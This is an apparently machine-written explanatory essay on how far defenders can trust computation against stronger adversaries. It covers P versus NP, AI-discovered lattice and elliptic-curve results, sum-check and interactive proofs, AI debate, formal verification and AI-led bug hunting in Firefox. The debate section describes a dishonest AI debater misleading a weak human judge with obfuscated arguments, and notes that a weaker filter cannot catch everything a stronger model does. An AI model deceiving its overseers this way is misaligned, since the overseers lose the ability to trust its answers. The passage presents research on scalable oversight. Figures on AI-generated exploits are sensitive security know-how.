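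In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking at 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group much faster than trying every one. If P equals NP and there is a practical algorithm for such problems, attackers could find short keys almost as easily as they check them, though they still couldn't break the one-time pad.

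Encryption could fail even if P does not equal NP. The inequality would show only that some problems in NP have hard cases, while a cipher needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. The cipher also needs a way to create a hard problem together with its answer, as Bob does when he multiplies two primes. Factoring could be easy even if P ≠ NP, because nobody has shown that it is among the hardest problems in NP.

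P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to live to see a proof, since it would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm. He also points out that even if P ≠ NP, programs could still solve all the cases people care about.

Recent results have moved expert opinion only slightly. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst-case time to solve a standard logic puzzle called satisfiability grows exponentially with the number of variables (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated refutation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson then lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent. He raised it to 96 after Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). VP ≠ VNP is the counterpart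 of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication, but a codebreaker's computer can use other operations too.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption, barely matters in practice and makes no real key easier to find. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is plain exhaustive search for any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a puzzle large enough for the algorithm to save any time.

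### The lattice results of November 2026

NIST's main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The problem is equivalent to finding the secret solution to a long list of equations that are each slightly wrong. Elimination easily solves exact equations, but here each step adds the errors together until they swamp the answer.

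An unstructured lattice needs a huge table of random coefficients. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, which save space by generating each block of 256 rows from a single row. Until recently, the most practical attacks did not use this pattern, and cryptographers treated structured and unstructured lattices as equally hard to break, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026).

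On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a set of results that its unreleased Claude models had found. The main one is a quantum algorithm that uses the pattern to attack certain structured lattices. Anthropic had shared the work two weeks earlier with several members of a panel of cryptographers, who assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group. It reports that if the number of structured components stays fixed and each has size n, the running time is:

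n^O(log n)

This is quasi-polynomial growth, which is faster than any fixed power of n but far slower than exponential. For example, when n rises from 256 to 65,536, the quasi-polynomial n^(log₂ n) grows from 2⁶⁴ to 2²⁵⁶, while the exponential 2ⁿ grows from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Enlarging the components therefore adds much less security against a quantum attacker than cryptographers had believed.

CIRG estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The formula does not imply that breaking ML-KEM, where n is 256, takes 2⁶⁴ steps, because it leaves out constants in the exponent, and the exponent also grows with the number of components. Older attacks on these standards need much less computation, and even those are far beyond practical reach.

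CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether this will make real systems easier to break. It advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also recommends using the highest security level that each application can support, and developing standards based on more varied mathematics. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

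Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theoretical case for cryptography based on unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported finding no better attack on these lattices with a quantum computer, and no better attack on any mainstream lattice system with an ordinary computer. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. The strength of this evidence depends on how thoroughly the models searched, and CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they spent.

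If AI gave attackers only more computation, defenders could easily offset each trillionfold increase by adding 40 bits to the key. The lattice attack is a better algorithm because it changes how quickly the required computation grows with the size of the problem, which extra processors cannot do. But it has not yet made any deployed system easier to break, so it is evidence of what AI can discover and only weak evidence that attackers will win.

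### The warning about cryptography in current use

A second set of discoveries may have more practical effect. On 2 December, the US government's main cybersecurity offices (ONCD, NSA, and CISA) announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day the NSA, which is also the US codebreaking agency, told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

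Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Neither they nor the government named the affected schemes.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from the NSA's detailed guidance that somebody had probably found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. The agency told operators to look for any curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. The curves to look for therefore included the 256-bit ones that secure much of the web. The agency still accepted RSA as a stopgap and mentioned no breakthrough in quantum hardware.

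Others read the evidence differently. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Valsorda's inference fits the guidance well, but the guidance is indirect evidence, and an agency might also list a scheme as a precaution.

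The best published attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on an ordinary computer. If Valsorda is right, a better algorithm has cut that number substantially. The NSA's acceptance of P-384 for now would then suggest that a longer key still helps, which was not true of SIKE. Bellovin likewise infers from RSA's continued approval that AI systems have made no progress on factoring.

### Traffic that attackers have already recorded

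A defender who replaces a broken cipher protects only the messages sent afterwards. When two computers agree on a key, they exchange public values that anyone on the route can record along with the encrypted messages. An attacker who later learns to break the scheme can calculate the old key from those values and read the recorded messages. Deleting the key after each conversation prevents anyone from stealing it, but doesn't prevent this calculation. The NSA warned in an advisory that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

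The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the danger as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years until the defender has finished switching and z the years until an attacker can break the old scheme. Some data will be exposed too early if:

x + y > z

If medical records must stay private for 20 years, the switch takes 5 years and the attack arrives in 15 years, then records sent just before the switch finishes become readable 10 years too soon. Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, whereas few people care who reads their shopping history that far in the future. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved the deadline for switching their systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

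Digital signatures are easier to repair than encryption. A forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts the old scheme, so a forger gains nothing from recorded traffic once every device rejects that scheme.

Defenders can protect secrecy in advance by combining two key-exchange schemes in a hybrid, which limits the damage if one is broken. One common version mixes a key from a 256-bit elliptic curve with another from ML-KEM, so an attacker who records the traffic must later break both to read it. Valsorda notes that the NSA, which previously opposed hybrids, now allows this one because it is the most widely available.

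## A weak checker facing a far stronger prover

Random numbers can also protect someone who has to rely on answers from a much more powerful party. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described this situation as an interactive proof. A prover with unlimited computing power makes a claim, and a verifier with an ordinary computer questions the prover and decides whether to accept the claim. The attacker is a dishonest prover, who wins if the verifier accepts a false claim.

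An interactive proof needs two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. Soundness means that the verifier will almost never accept a false claim, however clever the prover is. Either property is easy to get without the other. For example, a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound but not complete.

### The sum-check protocol

Around 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check the sum of a polynomial over every combination of 0s and 1s for its variables without adding up the terms. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ terms, and a computer adding 10¹⁸ of them a second would need about 40,000 years.

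A polynomial with three variables is enough to show the method:

g(x, y, z) = x²y + 3yz + z

All arithmetic here is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The prover claims that the eight values of g add up to 12.

1. The prover adds up g over y and z, leaves x as a variable, and sends the result, 2x² + 5.
2. The verifier checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 5 and 7, add up to 12.
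3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 4. The polynomial equals 37 there, so the prover must now show that g(4, y, z) adds up to 37 over y and z.

They then do the same for y and z.

| Variable | Polynomial sent | Verifier's check | Random number | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2x² + 5 | 5 + 7 = 12 | 4 | 37 |
| y | 35y + 1 | 1 + 36 = 37 | 2 | 71 |
| z | 7z + 32 | 32 + 39 = 71 | 5 | 67 |

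Finally, the verifier puts the three random numbers into the original formula. It gets g(4, 2, 5) = 32 + 30 + 5 = 67, which matches, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed 13 instead. The true polynomial would fail the first check, so the prover must send a false one, such as 2x² + x + 5, whose values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 8. At x = 4 this polynomial equals 41, but the true sum is 37. The prover must now defend the false claim of 41, which the verifier will catch in its final calculation.

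The prover escapes only if a false polynomial happens to equal the true one at the random number. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, and the prover gets one such chance for each variable. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) gives the standard limit on a cheating prover's chance of success:

number of variables × degree / size of the field

The field is the set of numbers in use, here the 101 remainders. The limit is about 6 per cent in this example. With 100 variables of degree 3 and a field of about 2⁶¹ numbers, it is 300/2⁶¹, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The formula does not include the prover's computing power, so the limit holds even if that power is unlimited. The verifier reads 100 short polynomials and evaluates g once.

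The prover must not know the random numbers in advance. If it had known that the verifier would pick 4, it could have sent 2x² + 72x + 20. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 13 modulo 101, and its value at 4 is the correct 37. Everything the prover had to show after that would have been true, and the verifier would have accepted the wrong total.

### What IP = PSPACE adds

Many problems that have nothing to do with sums can be turned into polynomials. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A logic puzzle then becomes a polynomial that equals 1 for every solution and 0 otherwise, so its sum is the number of solutions. In a large enough field, a prover can use sum-check to show that a puzzle has no solutions, though nobody knows a short written proof of that for puzzles in general.

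Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, however long that takes. PSPACE includes everything in NP, as well as questions such as who wins a long game with perfect play. Shamir showed that PSPACE is the same as IP, the class of problems whose answers an efficient verifier can check by questioning a prover.

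This result does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption, unlike the security of most ciphers. But an honest prover may need an infeasible amount of time to find the answers, so the theorem doesn't mean a real AI system could prove everything in PSPACE.

### Proofs and arguments

In complexity theory, a proof is sound against any prover, while an argument is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Arguments can be much shorter than proofs. A prover can often send an argument as a single message by replacing the verifier's random numbers with the output of a hash function, which scrambles the prover's own messages into numbers that are hard to predict.

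The prover can then try different false messages in private until the hash gives a lucky number. In the 100-variable example, about 10¹⁸ attempts would probably be enough, and the Bitcoin network computes more hashes than that every second. Designers therefore use larger fields, but a prover that found a weakness in the hash function might still be able to cheat.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that uses arguments of this kind. A company could commit to a particular AI model and then show users that each response came from it rather than from a cheaper substitute. This would not show whether the response was true.

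### Debate before a weak judge

A judge can also get help from a second strong party. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. For example, two systems can settle whether Black can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns by playing the game, one as Black and the other as White. The judge only needs to know the rules well enough to see who won.

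Irving and colleagues proved that an efficient judge can settle any problem in PSPACE this way if both sides play perfectly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of places in the transcript the judge must look at grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

Real debaters don't play perfectly, and a dishonest one can exploit this with an obfuscated argument. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a 2,048-bit RSA number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows the honest debater that the number is not prime, so it knows that one of the ten claims is false. But to find out which one, it would have to factor the number, which neither debater can do. Arguments like this arose unplanned in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

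*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by using debates that an honest side can win with limited computation. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, and that argument can be extremely long.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shorter format but changes the opponent's job. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until a person can judge what is left. If the prover named the right direction, it scores in proportion to the estimator's error.

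In the factoring example, the estimator can give each range a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so the range it picks will probably contain none. In that case the estimate is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If they split that range into ten again, the next estimate is wrong by about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little from obfuscation.

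Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against an estimator of any strength under two conditions. The prover must be able to answer every subquestion that its argument raises, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a few faulty studies will not change the majority. A chain of 1,000 necessary steps is much less stable. If each step has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 63 per cent. The judge would reject such an argument even if it were correct. An early version of the theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability, which three of the researchers later found and corrected.

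The guarantee against a dishonest prover is weaker. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. That term is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a prover that lied about just a few important ones could still score well. Debate therefore protects a weak judge only if the honest side is at least roughly as strong as the dishonest one. A judge without an honest debater that strong may be worse off, since complexity theorists have shown under cryptographic assumptions that a filter much weaker than the model it screens cannot catch everything harmful.

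### Machine-checked mathematics

Computers are well suited to checking long chains of necessary steps. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a person or an AI writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the kernel will reject it and the AI can try again.

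In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Anthropic's Claude model wrote the 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform Claude used, says this is more than five times the size of Lean's main mathematical library. A reader who trusts Lean's kernel to check the proof only has to check that the one-line final statement is Fermat's Last Theorem.

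A prover much cleverer than the kernel's programmers might find a bug that lets a false proof through. Lean (2026) recommends checking proofs with several independently written kernels, because disagreements between them expose bugs that checking with only one would miss. A false proof would then have to pass every kernel.

### Proofs about software

Formal verification applies the same method to programs. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

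Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watch for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a statement Claude had to prove, that the program would exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes.

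The number of such inputs has more than 160 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

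The time saved is very large, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what a detailed specification requires, while the library proofs mostly show that test programs don't crash. Where Claude had to fix a library first, the proof covers only the fixed version, so anyone running the old one is still exposed.

### What a proof leaves unprotected

A correct proof stops an attacker of any skill as long as its assumptions hold, so a strong attacker will look for something the proof does not cover, such as a wrong or incomplete specification. For example, a specification that only rules out crashes would allow a program that accepts an empty password. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

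Fuller specifications are hard to write correctly. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited a collection of 161 programming tasks with formal specifications and found arguable errors in 80, although the collection's creators had accepted every one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that specification and modelling have replaced proof-writing as the bottleneck. Some teams therefore divide the work. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, verified parts of a compression library by having AI agents write the proofs while people kept control of the specifications.

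Other software around a verified program can also fail. The blog kirancodes.me describes testing a compression program that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. The proof did not cover Lean's runtime, the code that supports Lean programs while they run, and the tests found a memory error there. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes reducing this problem by verifying the finished machine code, which removes the need to trust the compiler.

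Even a proof about machine code relies on a model of the hardware. On some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in the next, which an attacker can use to corrupt a program that has no bugs. The library proofs also assume that each program runs as a single thread, and they don't cover inputs of 64 megabytes or more. A program can stay under that size by refusing files that large, but a server that handles an endless stream of requests has no natural limit on its input.

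Attackers can also get in through people. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered a backdoor in liblzma, which Shlyakhtun and colleagues later worked on. The attacker had spent more than two years earning the trust of the library's maintainer, then hid the malicious code in files that the build process added to the finished library, so a proof about the ordinary source code would not have revealed it.

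## Finding every security flaw in Firefox

Nobody has proved that a complete mainstream web browser is free of security flaws, so browser developers have to search for flaws and fix the ones they find. Mozilla's Firefox browser has hundreds of millions of users and runs code from every website they visit. Many attackers look for a zero-day, a flaw they know about and the defender does not. If Mozilla found and fixed every flaw first, even a far more capable attacker would have no zero-days to use against Firefox.

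### Two searches of the same program

Garfinkel and Dafoe model an attacker and a defender who search the same program separately. The program has N flaws, the attacker spends effort A and the defender spends effort D. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average, until none are left. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share that the defender missed. If there are 10 flaws and each side finds 5, the defender misses on average half of the attacker's five, leaving 2.5 zero-days.

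| Effort on each side | Zero-days if the searches are independent | Zero-days if both sides find the same flaws | Zero-days if the searches are independent and the attacker also finds three flaws the defender can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

When both sides have searched only a little, they have probably found different flaws, so more searching by both sides gives the attacker more zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this effect "gap exploitation". As the defender gets close to finding every flaw, the attacker still finds more, but the defender already knows about nearly all of them. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker first and the defender later, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion. If only the defender searches more, the defender always gains.

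The defender has to find very nearly every flaw, because an attacker may need only one zero-day. If a program has 10 flaws and the defender finds 8, an attacker with unlimited effort will find the other two. If a program has 1,000 flaws and the defender finds 990, an attacker who finds 100 at random still has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten that the defender missed.

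### Testing the assumptions

Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so defenders' searches hardly reduce the supply of zero-days. This holds when both sides have found few of the flaws. A defender who finds 5 of 1,000 removes only half a per cent of the flaws an independent attacker could use. But Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the flaws found by highly optimised automated tools may overlap more than those found by human researchers, which would help the defender. If both sides always found the same flaws, the attacker would never get a zero-day.

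In the model, the last flaw is also no harder to find than the first. Suppose instead that each side searches at random and often finds the same flaws again. With 10 units of effort each, the defender finds only about 6.3 of the 10 flaws and the attacker has 2.3 zero-days. With 30 units each, the attacker still has about 0.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that diminishing returns like these don't change the general pattern, but saturation takes much more effort.

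New code is a more serious problem, because the model leaves out flaws added during the search. Suppose each release of a program adds 10 flaws, and the defender then finds a fixed share of the flaws present. The number left after each search settles at 10 if that share is half, and at about one if it is 90 per cent. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect automation to favour defenders decisively only if defenders can find large majorities of their flaws, faster than developers introduce new ones.

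The assumption that matters most for a contest with a stronger attacker is that both sides can find the same flaws. In the last column of the table, the attacker finds three extra flaws that the defender's tools cannot detect. All three remain even if the defender raises its effort from 10 units to 10,000. The defender needs a better tool, perhaps the same one the attacker has, or a way to remove flaws without finding them, such as redesigning the program or proving that a class of flaw is absent.

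### From 22 flaws to 271

Firefox was already one of the most thoroughly tested open-source programs when AI models began searching it for flaws on a large scale. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic first asked its Claude Opus 4.6 model to reproduce old Firefox flaws. Those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so Anthropic then asked it to find unknown ones in the current version.

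After 20 minutes, Claude reported a flaw in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. While the researchers were checking and reporting it, Claude found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. The researchers scanned nearly 6,000 files in total and sent Mozilla 112 reports. These contained 22 security flaws, which Claude had found in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. Most of the fixes came out in Firefox 148.

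Mozilla then built its own system, which it describes in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The system ran many copies of a model at once and told each to look for a flaw in a particular file. Each copy had to write and run a test that triggered the suspected flaw, which filtered out most false alarms. Earlier experiments with older models had produced too many to be practical.

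In April 2026 Mozilla released Firefox 150, which fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model. Mozilla rated 180 of the flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw. More than 100 people contributed code to the whole effort.

Mythos Preview was not necessarily 12 times as good as Opus 4.6 at finding flaws. Mozilla had a better search system by the time it used Mythos Preview, and its staff had found many more flaws with Opus 4.6 after the first 22. But Mozilla reports that switching to a stronger model improved every stage of the work, from finding a possible flaw to demonstrating it and explaining its effects.

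### Later releases and a change in counting

The discoveries continued after April, but Mozilla changed both how often it releases Firefox and how it counts flaws.

| Period or release | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20–30 a month | All security fixes |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 a month | All security fixes |
| April 2026 | 423 | All security fixes, including the 271 |
| Firefox 152, June 2026 | 40 | Advisory entries, three of them for groups of flaws |
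| Firefox 159, October 2026 | 167 | Advisory entries after Mozilla stopped grouping flaws |

Each entry in a Mozilla security advisory has a CVE number, an identifier from a public catalogue of software flaws. Mozilla used to group many flaws found by its own staff under a single number. For Firefox 150, three such entries covered 316 flaws, so a reader who counted entries would have missed nearly all of them. Mozilla had found some of these flaws without Mythos Preview.

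Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla was publishing a separate entry for each flaw by November. They warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since companies don't have to list flaws they find themselves. The rise from 40 entries in Firefox 152 to 167 in Firefox 159 is therefore weak evidence of whether Mozilla was fixing more flaws. The advisory for Firefox 152 (Mozilla, 2026) has three grouped entries and does not give the number of flaws in them.

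The figure of 167 comes from Arghire's *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (2026). According to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), 108 were high severity, 52 moderate and 7 low. None was rated critical, a rating Mozilla reserves for serious flaws that are already public or being used by attackers.

On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in computer security. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and shown that 30 known ones were worse than Mozilla had thought. Mozilla reportedly credited OpenAI in the advisory for Firefox 159, so some of the 81 are probably among the 167.

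### Are the flaws running out?

In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* said that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could finally find them all. It argued that attackers had until then benefited from flaws that people could find but automated tools could not. An attacker could spend months looking for one such flaw, while the defender had to search the whole browser with too few experts. If machines can find everything experts can, the attacker loses that advantage.

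Any given version of Firefox has a finite number of flaws, but that number could be very large, and the code keeps changing. The claim is useful only if defenders can afford to find nearly all the flaws.

The clearest evidence would be that repeated searches find fewer and fewer flaws. Suppose Mozilla ran one model repeatedly over the same code, with the same budget each time, and fixed whatever it found. If the model were running out of flaws it could find, the counts might be 271, 90, 30 and 10. In a browser that keeps changing, the count would eventually level off at roughly the number of flaws that each release adds. In the earlier example with 10 new flaws per release, the defender ends up fixing 10 per release whether it finds half of the flaws present or 90 per cent. A low, steady count therefore doesn't show how many flaws remain.

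Another test would be to search the same code with a stronger model. If it found only a few more flaws, there would probably be few left. If it found another 300, the earlier decline would have reflected only the weaker model's limits.

The published figures do not show a decline. Firefox has released new versions more often since September, every two weeks according to OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026). If every release fixed 167 flaws, that would be about 360 a month, somewhat below April's 423 but more than ten times the usual rate in 2025. The share of high-severity flaws also barely changed, from 66 per cent of the 271 to 65 per cent of the 167.

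But these figures can't rule out a decline, because too much else changed. Mozilla and outside researchers used different models, and one busy release may not be typical. In May, Mozilla said it still had more flaws to find and was concentrating on selected parts of the code, so later counts may include parts that nobody had scanned before. On 17 November, Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026) listed two more high-severity flaws. That was a small update between main releases, so the low count doesn't show that the flaws are running out.

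Mozilla could estimate the number remaining with a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Here, a newer model would search the version of Firefox that existed before Mozilla fixed the 271. If it found 300 flaws, including 240 of the 271, the estimated total would be:

271 × 300 / 240 ≈ 339

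The two searches together would have found 331 flaws, leaving about 8 undiscovered. If only 60 of the 271 had been found again, the estimated total would be 1,355, with about 840 still unknown.

This method assumes that the searches are independent. If both models tend to notice the same flaws, the overlap will be large even when many others remain, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither model can find. The 81 flaws from GPT-6 Cyber can't make up for this, because OpenAI searched the browser after Mozilla had already removed hundreds of flaws. Mythos Preview may have been unable to find those 81, it may not have searched the right places, or some may have been in new code.

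### More flaws or new kinds of flaw?

Mozilla's other main claim in April, about flaws that a defender can't see, was that it had found no kind of flaw that people could find but Mythos Preview could not. It had also seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. It expected that later models would not find such flaws either, because people design Firefox in separate parts so that they can reason about each one.

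The examples Mozilla published in May fit this description. One flaw had been in the code for 20 years. Another involved an HTML table with more than 65,535 rows, the most the browser's 16-bit counter could hold, so the count overflowed. Automated tests had missed it for years, but a programmer can understand it in a minute. Several others required the model to combine events in distant parts of the browser in exactly the right order. These flaws are hard to find, but they belong to familiar types, such as using memory after the program has released it.

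This is reasonable evidence that the models were finding more flaws rather than new kinds. If a model had caused a crash that nobody could explain, Mozilla's engineers would probably have noticed when they tried to fix it. But it is much easier to say that an expert could have found a flaw once you have seen it, and one of these flaws had gone unreported for 20 years. Mozilla's system also depends heavily on tests that detect known types of memory error. A new kind of flaw might not trigger them, so the system would be least likely to record the flaws that would disprove Mozilla's claim.

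If Mozilla is right, a stronger attacker's advantage is mainly speed and thoroughness, which a defender can match by running a similar model. The 81 flaws OpenAI found are consistent with this, since they could all be of familiar types. But they show that after a defender has searched with one good model, an attacker using another may still find flaws.

### Using a flaw in an attack

A count of flaws overstates what an attacker can do, because finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Ben Asher and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to turn the flaws it had found into working attacks. In several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, the model succeeded with only two flaws. Even those attacks worked only in a test environment that lacked some of Firefox's protections. The researchers concluded that models were better at helping defenders than attackers for the time being, but doubted that this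 would last.

In November, Bot Mutiny reported that GPT-6 Cyber had produced working attacks for 948 of the 1,724 Linux flaws it had reproduced. An earlier OpenAI model had produced 166 with the same research system. Mozilla's policy of fixing serious memory errors without waiting for proof that they can be exploited therefore looks sensible.

An attacker who wants to take over a computer through Firefox also usually needs more than one flaw. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a separate process with few privileges. The attacker must take over that process and then escape from it, and may also have to get past protections in the operating system. Suppose an attacker knows five ways to take over the process and two ways to escape. That gives ten combinations, but the defender can block them all by fixing the two escapes. The defender therefore only needs to find every flaw in one of the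 layers that the attacker must cross, rather than every flaw in the browser.

Mozilla made the search for sandbox escapes realistic by letting the model rewrite the code inside the sandbox, as if an attacker already controlled it. Many of the published examples were escapes, which ordinary automated tests are bad at finding.

The logs also recorded failed attacks. In earlier years, researchers had escaped from the sandbox by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Instead of fixing each case separately, Mozilla changed the design so that Firefox locks these templates by default. The models tried this route many times and failed. A change like this also blocks attacks that use flaws nobody has found, so it can protect a defender against an attacker with better tools. It doesn't stop escapes by other routes, and Mozilla says it can't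 stop all other work to rewrite decades of older code in a safer programming language.

### Code that people cannot follow

Mozilla qualified its optimism in a footnote to the April announcement. It warned that as developers use more AI to write software, the code may become too complex for people to understand. The complexity of flaws could then grow at least as fast as the ability to find them. Mozilla considers it essential that people can still understand critical software such as browsers and operating systems.

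This warning weakens the case that people will be able to find every kind of future flaw, because that case depends on people being able to follow Firefox's design. If AI systems wrote code that only the strongest models could understand, a defender with a weaker model might face many flaws it could not detect. More searching would not help, as with the three extra flaws in the model. Mozilla also planned to have its system check each change as developers add it to the browser. That could stop many new flaws before release, provided the checking model understands the code at least as well as the attacker's model.

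In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula leaves this step out, because it treats a flaw as useless to the attacker as soon as the defender has found it. In practice, an attacker can still use the flaw against anyone who has not installed the fix.

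## The race between a software fix and an attack

Attackers and users therefore race each other once a developer publishes a fix. Speed matters far more here than for the thief guessing a bank card's code. In some races, a lead of a fraction of a second can decide the result.

### Stale prices on a stock exchange

Suppose a trader offers to sell shares at £10.01, and news then raises their value to £10.11. The trader tries to withdraw the offer, while rivals who saw the same news try to buy at the old price and gain 10p a share. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so whoever's message arrives first wins.

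Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, modelled this race. If N traders are equally fast, each is equally likely to arrive first, and the one defending the offer loses with probability:

(N − 1) / N

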